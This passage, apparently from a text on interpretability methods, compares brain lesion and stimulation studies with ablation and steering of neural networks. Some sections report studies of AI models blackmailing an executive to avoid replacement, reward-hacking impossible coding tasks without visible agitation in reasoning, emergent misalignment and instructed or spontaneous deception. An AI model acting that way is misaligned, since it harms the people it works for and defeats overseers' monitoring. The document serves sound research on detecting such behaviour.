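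No replacement value is neutral in every network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing numbers of units in an image classifier in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, and found that replacing each unit's activity with its average did more damage than setting it to zero. For language models, Rushing and Nanda (2024) recommend avoiding zeros in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, because they can greatly change the overall size of the model's activity. They also warn that any ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, where it may behave erratically.

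### Selective units and important units

A researcher looking for something to ablate will probably start with the units that respond most selectively to the topic. Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend on such units more than on others. They used three image classifiers, from a small one for handwritten digits to a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured each unit's selectivity as

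$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is its average activity for the category that excites it most and $\mu_{rest}$ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. In the digit network, the correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although this negative correlation came mostly from the early layers.

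However, Morcos and colleagues measured damage over all categories together, which makes specialised units look unimportant. If removing a unit made an ImageNet network fail on every picture in one category and on nothing else, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured the damage to each category separately. Removing one unit tended to seriously reduce accuracy on a few categories, and the unit's selectivity predicted this damage reasonably well.

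*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating single units also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need selectivity, and that in some cases it made them worse.

The best evidence that selective units matter comes from removing whole groups of them. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained a network to tell photographs apart without category labels. They found its face-selective units with the kind of test images neuroscientists use to find face regions in the brain, then set all of those units to zero. Accuracy fell by 53.2 percentage points in the ten ImageNet categories most affected. Removing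 the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy in the same categories by 2.4 points.

Across all 1,000 categories, the more strongly a category normally activated a group of selective units, the more the network's recognition of that category suffered when the group was removed (an average correlation of −0.57). This relationship disappeared when Prince and colleagues removed random groups of the same size. Activity can therefore be a fair guide to importance, at least for groups of similar units and for damage to specific abilities. The units' labels were a less reliable guide to which categories depended on them. Removing "face" units most impaired recognition of several breeds of dog and of objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts, while removing "word" units made insects harder to recognise.

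Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, compared category-selective units in artificial networks with the human brain regions they seem to resemble. Different people's face regions responded almost identically to a set of 515 photographs, with a typical correlation of 0.98 after correction for noise. The face-selective units of the best of 35 networks fell short of this by 0.32. Dipani and Ratan Murty then predicted the brain responses from each network's activity. Leaving out the selective units made little difference, while using only those units made the predictions substantially worse.

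Hu and colleagues cite this result and the one from Morcos's group as evidence that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its importance for a task. But the 2026 test measured how well the units predict activity in human brains, not how much the networks depend on them for recognition, so it doesn't contradict the large deficits that Prince and colleagues found.

These studies suggest removing a "deception" feature together with other features that respond to similar inputs, then measuring deception specifically. A general test of the model's abilities could easily miss the effect.

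### Self-repair

A language model predicts the next token by giving every possible token a score, called a logit. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model calculates the scores from the final total. Researchers can therefore calculate a part's direct effect, which is how much it adds directly to the right token's score. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes any changes in later layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a part should also deprive later parts of information.

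McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect on the answer's score with the total effect of replacing that layer's output. They used a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. In one example, they replaced the output of the attention heads in layer 18, and the heads in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than usual. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. When a middle layer's output was replaced, such changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

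The model compensated for the missing part even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches parts off during training and might otherwise explain the ability. It did so within a single prediction, whereas songbirds took a day or more to recover their song after losing a brain area.

Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. They defined

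$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablation has hidden 60% of the head's direct contribution.

Some of this is just arithmetic. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the final total by a number $S$ that is proportional to the total's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller too, and whatever remains counts for more. For a head with no later parts to react to its removal,

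$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a score of 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing a head that adds 0.5 then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution, although no other part of the model changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

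Self-repair can also come from neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier output. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Calling this repair is a little misleading, because the head's net effect on the score was only 0.3 to begin with.

Self-repair varies greatly from token to token and sometimes overshoots, so that the model does better without the ablated head. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction for it. Because the repair is usually incomplete, they can still use ablation to find the most important parts of a model, but a small effect from removing a part does not show that the part was idle.

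### Several sufficient pathways

Ablation can miss a part that matters even if nothing else in the model changes to make up for its loss. Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two features is active, and a request for bomb-making instructions activates both. Ablating both features stops the refusal, but ablating either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

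*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the same behaviour, is common in neural networks. Two research groups could each find a different sufficient pathway and publish explanations that look complete but disagree.

Testing every combination of features isn't practical. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and SAE dictionaries often contain far more features. Researchers therefore have to choose which features to test together, and those that share a label or tend to be active on the same inputs are a sensible place to start.

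### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers who know where a model stores something might expect that to be the best place to change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model stores facts. They scrambled the model's activity for the subject of a prompt, such as the Space Needle, then restored the activity in one place at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. Restoring activity in certain middle layers was especially effective, and the group edited facts by changing the weights there.

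Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing a fact gave them almost no information about which layer was best for editing it. Edits often worked in layers where tracing suggested that the fact was not stored. Tracing is used to find activity that carries the fact, while an edit only has to override the answer somewhere along the way.

Later results are mixed. Phillip Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, made more robust edits by targeting the components that look up a fact, so understanding the mechanism better can help. But Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, gave an example in which carefully optimised edits worked very well even at randomly chosen places. So even if editing one layer stopped a model from deceiving people, that would not show that the deception came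 from that layer.

### Stroke patients as an outside check

Fridriksson and colleagues propose checking ablations of language models against what strokes do to human language. They worked with two tests, picture naming (214 patients) and sentence completion (184 patients), and sorted the patients' mistakes into types. Calling a sheep a "goat" is an error of meaning, for example, and "sheeb" is an error of sound. Their method has four steps:

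1. Train a statistical model on the patients to predict damage in 24 language-related brain areas from the proportions of each type of error.
2. Disturb one layer of a language model with 13 billion parameters and give it the same tests.
3. Feed the language model's errors into the statistical model, which returns the brain damage that a patient with those errors would be expected to have.
4. Compare this predicted damage with the real damage of the five patients whose errors were most similar, and with that of five patients chosen at random.

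The researchers disturbed the layer without removing any of it, by multiplying a random selection of its weights by $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They repeated this with different layers and amounts of noise.

The predicted damage resembled the matched patients' damage more than random patients' damage in 67.1% of 1,987 versions of the naming test and 68.3% of 2,228 versions of the sentence test. On average, the correlation with matched patients was only 0.013 higher for naming and 0.071 higher for sentences. The statistical model was also fairly weak, explaining at most 26% of the variation in damage to any area.

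A more serious problem is that the comparison provides little information about the language model. The statistical model learned from these same patients which errors go with which damage. If an invented list of errors resembled those of five patients, the predicted damage would tend to resemble theirs too. Fridriksson and colleagues write that their method does not guarantee a match, but testing invented lists would show how much of the match comes from the method itself. They do acknowledge that the patient data could explain one of their findings, that errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain pathways.

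Their method also assumes that the same type of error means the same thing in a person and a model. They give a good reason to doubt this. A badly disturbed model may fail to answer because its whole output has collapsed, while a patient who fails to answer may be trying to find a word. Errors of sound were rare in the model, probably because it works with whole words and pieces of words. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in companies that hold patents on the approach.

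More informatively, errors of meaning were most common when the noise was in roughly layers 8 to 20 of 40. The group proposes a reverse test of whether patients with problems of meaning consistently match disturbances in those layers and patients with problems of sound match disturbances in others. This could provide an outside check on claims about language. A similar check on claims about goals would be much harder, because no comparable map links strokes to the loss of a wish to deceive.

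### What ablation can show about a goal

Suppose an AI agent is selling a used car for its owner. Its instructions mention a crash, but it tells a buyer that the car has never been in an accident. Researchers suspect that it aims to mislead the buyer, so they ablate a feature labelled "deception" and run the conversation again.

| | The agent was pursuing this goal | The agent was not pursuing this goal |
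|---|---|---|
| **The false claim stops** | The feature may carry the goal, or something the goal depended on, such as the ability to represent the topic or invent a cover story. | The feature may support a habit of writing flattering adverts, or the ablation may have damaged the agent's writing in general. |
| **The false claim continues** | Other features may carry the goal, later layers may have compensated, or the label may be wrong. | The claim may have another cause, such as confusion with a different car, and the feature may only register the topic. |

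The experiment shows whether ablation stops the false claim, but the researchers want to know whether the agent has the goal. If ablation would stop the claim 60% of the time when the agent has the goal and 50% of the time when it doesn't, seeing it stop gives a Bayes factor of only 1.2 in favor of the goal.

Removing part of a network is most misleading when it stops a behaviour because the model can no longer represent the topic. Losing the concept of theft would stop a burglar from stealing, but it would also stop a detective from catching thieves, even though she never wanted to steal. Similarly, an agent that can't represent car accidents can't make up a story about one, but it might still deceive someone by hiding a car's worn brakes.

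Researchers can check for this by asking the ablated model to explain what deception is, find the lie in someone else's advert and write dialogue for a dishonest character. If it fails at these tasks, the ablation has probably removed its understanding of deception. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting in advance what an intervention should change and what it should leave alone. Here, the model should stop making the false claim but still understand deception and do its honest work as before, and ablating random features of similar strength should not have the same effect.

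If a model passed all these checks, there would be good evidence that the feature contributes specifically to the false claim. But the feature could still belong to a habit of praising cars. Researchers could test this by restoring the feature and giving the agent a buyer who has already read the crash report. A habit would probably produce the same claim even though this buyer won't believe it.

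## Stimulating brains and steering models

Researchers can also force a part's activity up and see whether the behaviour follows. If it does, the extra activity was enough to shift the behaviour in that setting. Recordings can't establish this, since a pattern might accompany a model's lies only because something else, such as a threat in the prompt, causes both. Raising the pattern on a random half of the trials rules out that explanation, because threats are then equally common with and without the extra activity. Removal can't establish it either, because a part can be needed for a behaviour without being enough to shift it, as a power cord is needed for a radio to play.

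The words "in that setting" matter. Pressing a car's accelerator moves the car only if the engine is running and in gear.

### Electrodes in the brain

Area MT, which monkeys need for judging motion, is a convenient place to try this. More than 90% of its neurons prefer a particular direction of motion, and neurons with similar preferences sit together in columns, so an electrode can excite a cluster of cells that mostly prefer upward motion, for example. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments that used the same kind of task as the LIP studies, in which only some of the dots in a patch moved together. After the experimenters destroyed part of MT, the monkeys needed three to eight times as many dots to move together before they could tell the direction. But the group pointed out that MT might just supply a general drive to another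 area that carries the direction signals.

Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) tested this by stimulating the cells, in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*. On half of the trials, they passed a train of tiny pulses (10 microamperes, 200 times a second) through the electrode while the dots were on the screen. The dots moved either in the direction that the nearby cells preferred or in the opposite one. The current shifted the monkeys' judgements towards the preferred direction. A general drive would not favour that direction, so the cells must supply information about direction.

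The effect of stimulation resembles adding real motion to the display. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey answers "up" half the time when the dots move at random and 75% of the time when a tenth of them move up. If stimulating cells that prefer upward motion also produces 75% during random motion, the current has the same effect on the monkey's choices as moving a tenth of the dots up. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer whenever they were ready, and found that the current sped up decisions for the cells' preferred direction and slowed decisions for the opposite one.

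The monkeys got a drink for correct answers. The current changed their judgement of how the dots were moving, but nothing suggests that it changed how much they wanted the drink. Artificially increasing neural activity can therefore change an animal's behaviour without changing its goal.

Doctors sometimes place temporary electrodes in a patient's brain for medical reasons, and the patient can describe what the current does. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues studied one such patient in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception* (2012). They first used recordings and scans to find face-selective areas in the right fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Mild stimulation of two clusters of nerve cells half an inch apart then altered how the patient saw faces, according to Medical Xpress' *Precisely targeted electrical brain stimulation alters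 perception of faces, study finds* (2012).

The researchers had stimulated the two places together, so they could not tell which one mattered. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human temporal cortex* describes a later patient in whom they stimulated sites separately. Current at one site distorted how he saw his own face in the mirror and a cartoon face on paper, and made him see a face when his eyes were closed. Two other sites, only 1 cm away, were also face-selective, but stimulating them had no effect. From recordings alone, all three sites would have looked equally likely to matter for seeing faces.

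### Where the current goes

A current excites cells near the electrode, which then affect the regions they connect to. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports on a patient with electrodes in several parts of the face network. Stimulating any of four face-selective regions changed activity in distant ones, some in the other half of the brain.

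The current reduced the distant regions' selectivity for faces. Forcing activity up in one place can thus disturb processing in another, much as a lesion can. A distorted face might result from an added signal or a disrupted one, and only the patient who saw a face while their own eyes were closed provides clear evidence of an added signal.

Stimulation may also produce a state that never occurs naturally. No moving picture makes a cluster of neurons fire in step with a regular train of 200 pulses a second. An experiment with such pulses shows how the brain responds to them, but researchers still have to argue that it responds the same way to ordinary activity. The MT experiments are convincing partly because recording, lesions and stimulation all support the same role for MT.

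### Steering as arithmetic

Steering a language model is simple by comparison. If $x$ is the model's activity at one token and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the researcher replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

and lets the rest of the computation continue. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the activity along the direction and a negative one pushes it the other way. Researchers often take $v$ from an SAE dictionary, or compute it by averaging the model's activity over two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other.

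Steering has its own version of spreading current. If a later part of the model computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, steering changes the result by

$$w \cdot x' - w \cdot x = \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

so it affects every part whose weights are not at right angles to $v$. Suppose that the directions for deception and urgency have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding 10 units of "deception" then also adds 3 units of "urgency", and the urgency might be what changes the answer.

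Researchers often give the steering strength as a fraction of the activity's usual length, which can make a push sound gentler than it is. If the activity had 10,000 dimensions and spread evenly over them, its typical component along any one direction would be 1% of its length. A push of strength 0.05 would then be five times that typical component. Real activity is far from evenly spread, so judging a push fairly requires measuring how much the activity normally varies along the chosen direction.

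### "Desperate" and "calm"

In Anthropic's emotion study of April 2026, researchers used emotion vectors to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 in situations with an incentive to misbehave. They built a vector for each of 171 emotions, using 1,200 short stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions from each emotion's average, to cancel out what the stories had in common. They also removed the main directions in which activity varies on emotionally neutral text.

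In a first test, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its preferences into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even choice into a 77% preference. Across 35 emotions, those whose activity best predicted the model's preferences also tended to shift them most under steering (a correlation of 0.85), so in this test recordings were a good guide to the effects of intervention.

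In the test with Claude as an email assistant facing replacement, it also learns that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. The researchers used an earlier version of the model, because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. At a strength of 0.05, Anthropic found these rates:

| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
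| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Blackmail peaked at moderate steering toward "angry" and declined with stronger steering, because the assistant then told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. These runs would have looked like an improvement if judged only by the blackmail rate.

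The second test used seven programming tasks whose requirements nobody could meet honestly. The model could admit this or cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. As the steering strength for "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Over the same range for "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10%.

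One task was to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a formula could give the total without any adding. Under "desperate" steering, the model wrote code that checked ten entries for even spacing and then applied the formula, which would give a wrong total if the list became irregular later. Its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, and Anthropic describes it as composed and methodical. When the researchers steered away from "calm" instead, the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. Someone monitoring only the text could have spotted the agitation only in the second case.

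Steering with the "desperate" vector increased blackmail in one test and cheating in the other, so the vector cannot represent the model's goal in either. It may make the model more willing to use drastic means when ordinary ones fail, whatever its goal. The effect also depends on more than how unpleasant the emotion is, because steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail.

### A toxic persona

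The strongest case for a feature that controls misbehaviour comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier trained GPT-4o further on programming answers with deliberate security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same result with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

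To find out what had changed inside the model, they did not start from a label like "deception". They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity.
2. They gave 44 test questions to the original model and to nine misaligned versions, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They kept 1,000 for further testing.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers. They limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
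4. Only then did they look at the texts that activated the ten features most strongly.

The most effective feature, which the group named "toxic persona", was active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that use role-play to try to get round a model's safeguards. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and steering misaligned versions away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

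Other evidence supports the steering results. The rise in the feature's activity perfectly separated the study's misaligned models from the well-behaved ones. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. A reasoning model that the group rewarded for wrong answers sometimes wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona".

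Steering with different features also had different effects. The "toxic persona" feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often, but it did not increase factual errors, as a feature for satire did. If steering had merely damaged the model, we would expect the failures to be more similar.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was relatively easy. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grading model could detect it, and they compared models before and after brief training. They propose that ordinary training teaches a model many characters, and that further training on bad answers strengthens the characters likely to give them. If so, the feature represents a kind of character. A model playing a villain may describe a plan for world domination, but its answers to 44 questions do not show whether it would adapt that plan when something got in its way.

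### Random directions as a baseline

Pushing a model's internal activity in any direction might change its answer, so researchers repeat a steering experiment with random vectors of the same length. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) did this for models that judge the emotion in a picture. The random vectors changed the log-probability of an emotion by at most 0.31 on average, which is a factor of at most about 1.4 in its probability. Unlike the emotion vectors, they did not favour one emotion over the other five.

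The baseline can also be surprisingly high, as Luikham (2026) found with Llama 3.1 70B in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. In some prompts, Luikham told the model to deceive the user. In others, the situation only gave it a reason to, and Luikham used another model to classify whether it had. Luikham computed directions for fabrication (inventing an answer) and omission (leaving out the truth) in each setting.

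When Luikham averaged activity over the model's answers, the directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Two random directions in the model's 8,192-dimensional activity space would typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.011$. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception therefore share a component but still differ substantially.

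Luikham then took cases in which the model had spontaneously fabricated an answer, and steered against fabrication. The direction from instructed deception made 96.55% of the answers honest, and the one from spontaneous deception made 86.2% honest. (These percentages would fit 28 and 25 cases out of 29, so the sample was small.) Both directions clearly did better than six random directions, but the random ones still made 35% of the answers honest on average. Some of those answers might have changed without steering, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on another run.

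Detection and steering also worked best at different points in the text. The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer. A probe there could hardly tell whether the model was about to deceive spontaneously, with a balanced accuracy of 53%, compared with 93% during the answer. Evidently, a direction can push a model into or out of lying without reliably predicting that it will lie. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model was using the same direction when it lied on its own.

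### When steering picks the features

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* used steering both to choose its features and to test them. In 100 prompts, the researchers told the small model Qwen3-4B a secret word and that it had to stay hidden. A user then asked for the word, and the researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld it. They traced connections from words like "hidden" and "confidential" to features inside the model, steered those features, and kept the ones that flipped an answer. This produced a list of 112 "deception features".

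They then steered the ten features that occurred most often, on the same 100 prompts. Turning the ten down made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have withheld it. The features were on the list because steering them had flipped answers to similar prompts, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

Suppose researchers screen 5,000 features unrelated to deception, and strongly steering with any one of them has a 2% chance of flipping an answer. About 100 will pass the screen by chance. If the model always answers the same prompt in the same way, all 100 will pass again when retested on the same prompts. On new prompts, they will be no more likely to flip an answer than the 4,900 that failed.

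The comparison groups did not solve this problem, because the researchers drew them from the rest of the list. The comparison showed that some of the selected features have larger effects than others, but not that the selected features affect deception more than unrelated features do. A better test would choose features using half of the prompts and test them on the other half, alongside unscreened random features. It would also search for the best steering strength for the random features in the same way, since a search gives any feature more chances to succeed.

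Another result suggests that part of the effect was disruption. Turning the features up made 21% of the open answers secretive but also made half of the secretive answers open, which is hard to explain if the features simply control how deceptive the model is. The changes to the features were also very large. By the study's formulas, a feature with an activity of 2 went to 12 when turned up and to −8 when turned down, although a feature's activity is not normally negative.

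The label "deception" is doubtful here too, because the model was keeping a secret as instructed. A feature for confidentiality should affect that behavior whether or not it has any role in lying. In the Secret Hitler experiments, where the model lied outright, turning features labelled as deception up or down mostly failed to change the lying.

The toxic persona study has a milder form of the same problem, since it chose ten features out of 1,000 by their effect on the 44 questions. But a separate ranking that used only the texts from the extra training, not the test questions, still placed "toxic persona" and three sarcasm features in the top 100 of 2.1 million. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a 2026 follow-up, takes the same approach to smaller public models, steering features up in well-behaved models and down in misaligned ones.

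### A mouse that looks for cheese

Researchers can rarely point to a language model's goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with a visible goal. The network moves a mouse through a maze, and during training it was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in or near the top right corner. When researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

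About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of activity, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, the high values followed the cheese. To test whether the network used them, the group replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly by carrying the cheese's location, though they seem to carry a little other information too.

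Next they changed just one of the 32,768 numbers, setting it to +5.5 in one channel at a spot where there was no cheese. This often sent the mouse towards that spot. They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct path. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. But at 0.647 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move is only $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3%, and at 0.695 it is about 2.6%. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

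The edited activity may represent where the cheese is rather than a goal. A hungry person who has been lied to about where the biscuits are will walk to the wrong cupboard, but still wants biscuits. The edits could work in the same way, like the current in MT. Two details support this reading. The mouse sometimes ignored the edited spot, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so something else seems to determine whether it goes there. And when Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, the mouse often behaved as if it could not see the cheese, but adding the same difference did not make it seek the cheese any more than before.

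However, this network uses the cheese's location only to go there. A system this simple may not represent "the cheese is here" separately from "go here". Language models often keep a fact separate from what to do about it, since they can use the same fact for opposite purposes, as the detective and the burglar do.

The mouse meets part of the definition of goal pursuit, since it finds its way to cheese in mazes it has never seen. A full test would also change the value of the cheese. The closest test of the mouse's preferences is the fork where it must choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path.

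*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* searched a later layer of the same network for what sends the mouse to the corner. When channel 121 is very active, the mouse nearly always goes up. In mazes like those from training, the cheese is then nearly always up too, so a researcher who saw only these mazes would label the channel "the way to the cheese is up". In other mazes the mouse still goes up but usually misses the cheese, because the channel often points to the corner instead. When the cheese was in the bottom right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The channel pushes the mouse upwards, but whether this leads it to the cheese or the corner depends on the maze.

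More recent work has moved from where a network is heading to how it plans to get there. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, published in 2026, examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network has channels that each correspond to a direction, and a high value at one place in a channel means that a box there will be pushed that way. The network extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another route emerge. But the network only has to choose between routes, not outcomes, because every Sokoban puzzle has the same aim.

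## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers use recording, ablation and steering to explain how a brain or a language model works, but they can't look up whether the explanation is right. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a deadlock that this causes in neuroscience. Researchers need suitable data to test their methods, but they need methods they trust to tell whether their data are useful. A known-answer test avoids this problem by applying the method to a system that people already understand. If the system has nothing to find, any finding is a false alarm. Otherwise, researchers can compare the method's answer with the true one.

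### A dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, ran a standard brain-imaging analysis on a dead salmon, whose brain could not be active. They put the salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest, and they looked for voxels with a higher signal during the photographs.

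The group tested 8,064 voxels. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests (p < 0.001). Sixteen voxels passed, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

One in a thousand sounds strict, but 8,064 tests at that threshold should produce about eight false positives. If the voxels were independent, the probability of at least one would be

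$$1 - 0.999^{8064} \approx 0.9997$$

Neighbouring voxels are correlated, partly because the analysis blurs the image slightly to reduce noise. A random high value therefore tends to raise the values of the voxels around it. False positives come in clumps, so their number can easily be well above eight, and a clump looks much more like a brain region than scattered dots do.

Researchers commonly correct for the number of tests in two ways. The first limits the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the scan. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a 5% limit for the whole salmon would require each voxel to reach p < 0.000006. This is too strict for most scans because neighbouring voxels aren't separate tests, and Bennett's group used a method that accounts for the blurring. The second approach limits the expected share of false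 positives among the voxels called active. With 16 active voxels and about eight expected by chance, roughly half would be false positives. Neither correction left any active voxels in the salmon, even when the group relaxed the limits from 5% to 25%.

Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 already corrected for multiple comparisons, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had done so.

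Searching a model's features raises the same problem on a larger scale. At p < 0.001, a search through 65,000 features, as in the insider-trading experiment, should turn up about 65 by chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes most of these, but it doesn't fix wrong labels.

### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists collecting many identical radios, shooting them with metal particles, and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. In his view, they would understand the radio only once they could repair a broken one.

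Jonas and Kording (2017) took up this idea in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a system closer to a brain in complexity. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Hobbyists had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how the chip's 3,510 main transistors, which are tiny switches, connect. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip and read the state of every switch at every moment while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

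Engineers can explain how a chip runs a game. The game is a list of instructions in memory, which the chip fetches one at a time. A part called the decoder turns each instruction into signals that make other parts do something simple, such as adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuits that add are made of logic gates, and the gates are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked how much of this explanation a neuroscientist's methods would recover.

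**Lesions.** They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. For 1,565 transistors, all three games did. For another 1,560, none did. That leaves 385 transistors that stopped some games and not others. (The paper gives 200 that stopped two games and 186 that stopped one, which is one too many.)

The chip contains nothing specific to Donkey Kong, because the game is stored in the memory that the chip reads from. Yet removing a single transistor can stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two games. Suppose that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three that does a subtraction before its first frame. Removing any transistor that the chip needs only for subtraction will then stop only Donkey Kong. That result is correct and repeatable, but it would be wrong to call the part a "Donkey Kong transistor", as testing a fourth game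 that also subtracts would show.

Ablating a language model's features can mislead researchers in the same way if they test only a few tasks. If removing a feature stops the model from lying but doesn't affect its arithmetic or translation, the feature might just help the model track who knows what.

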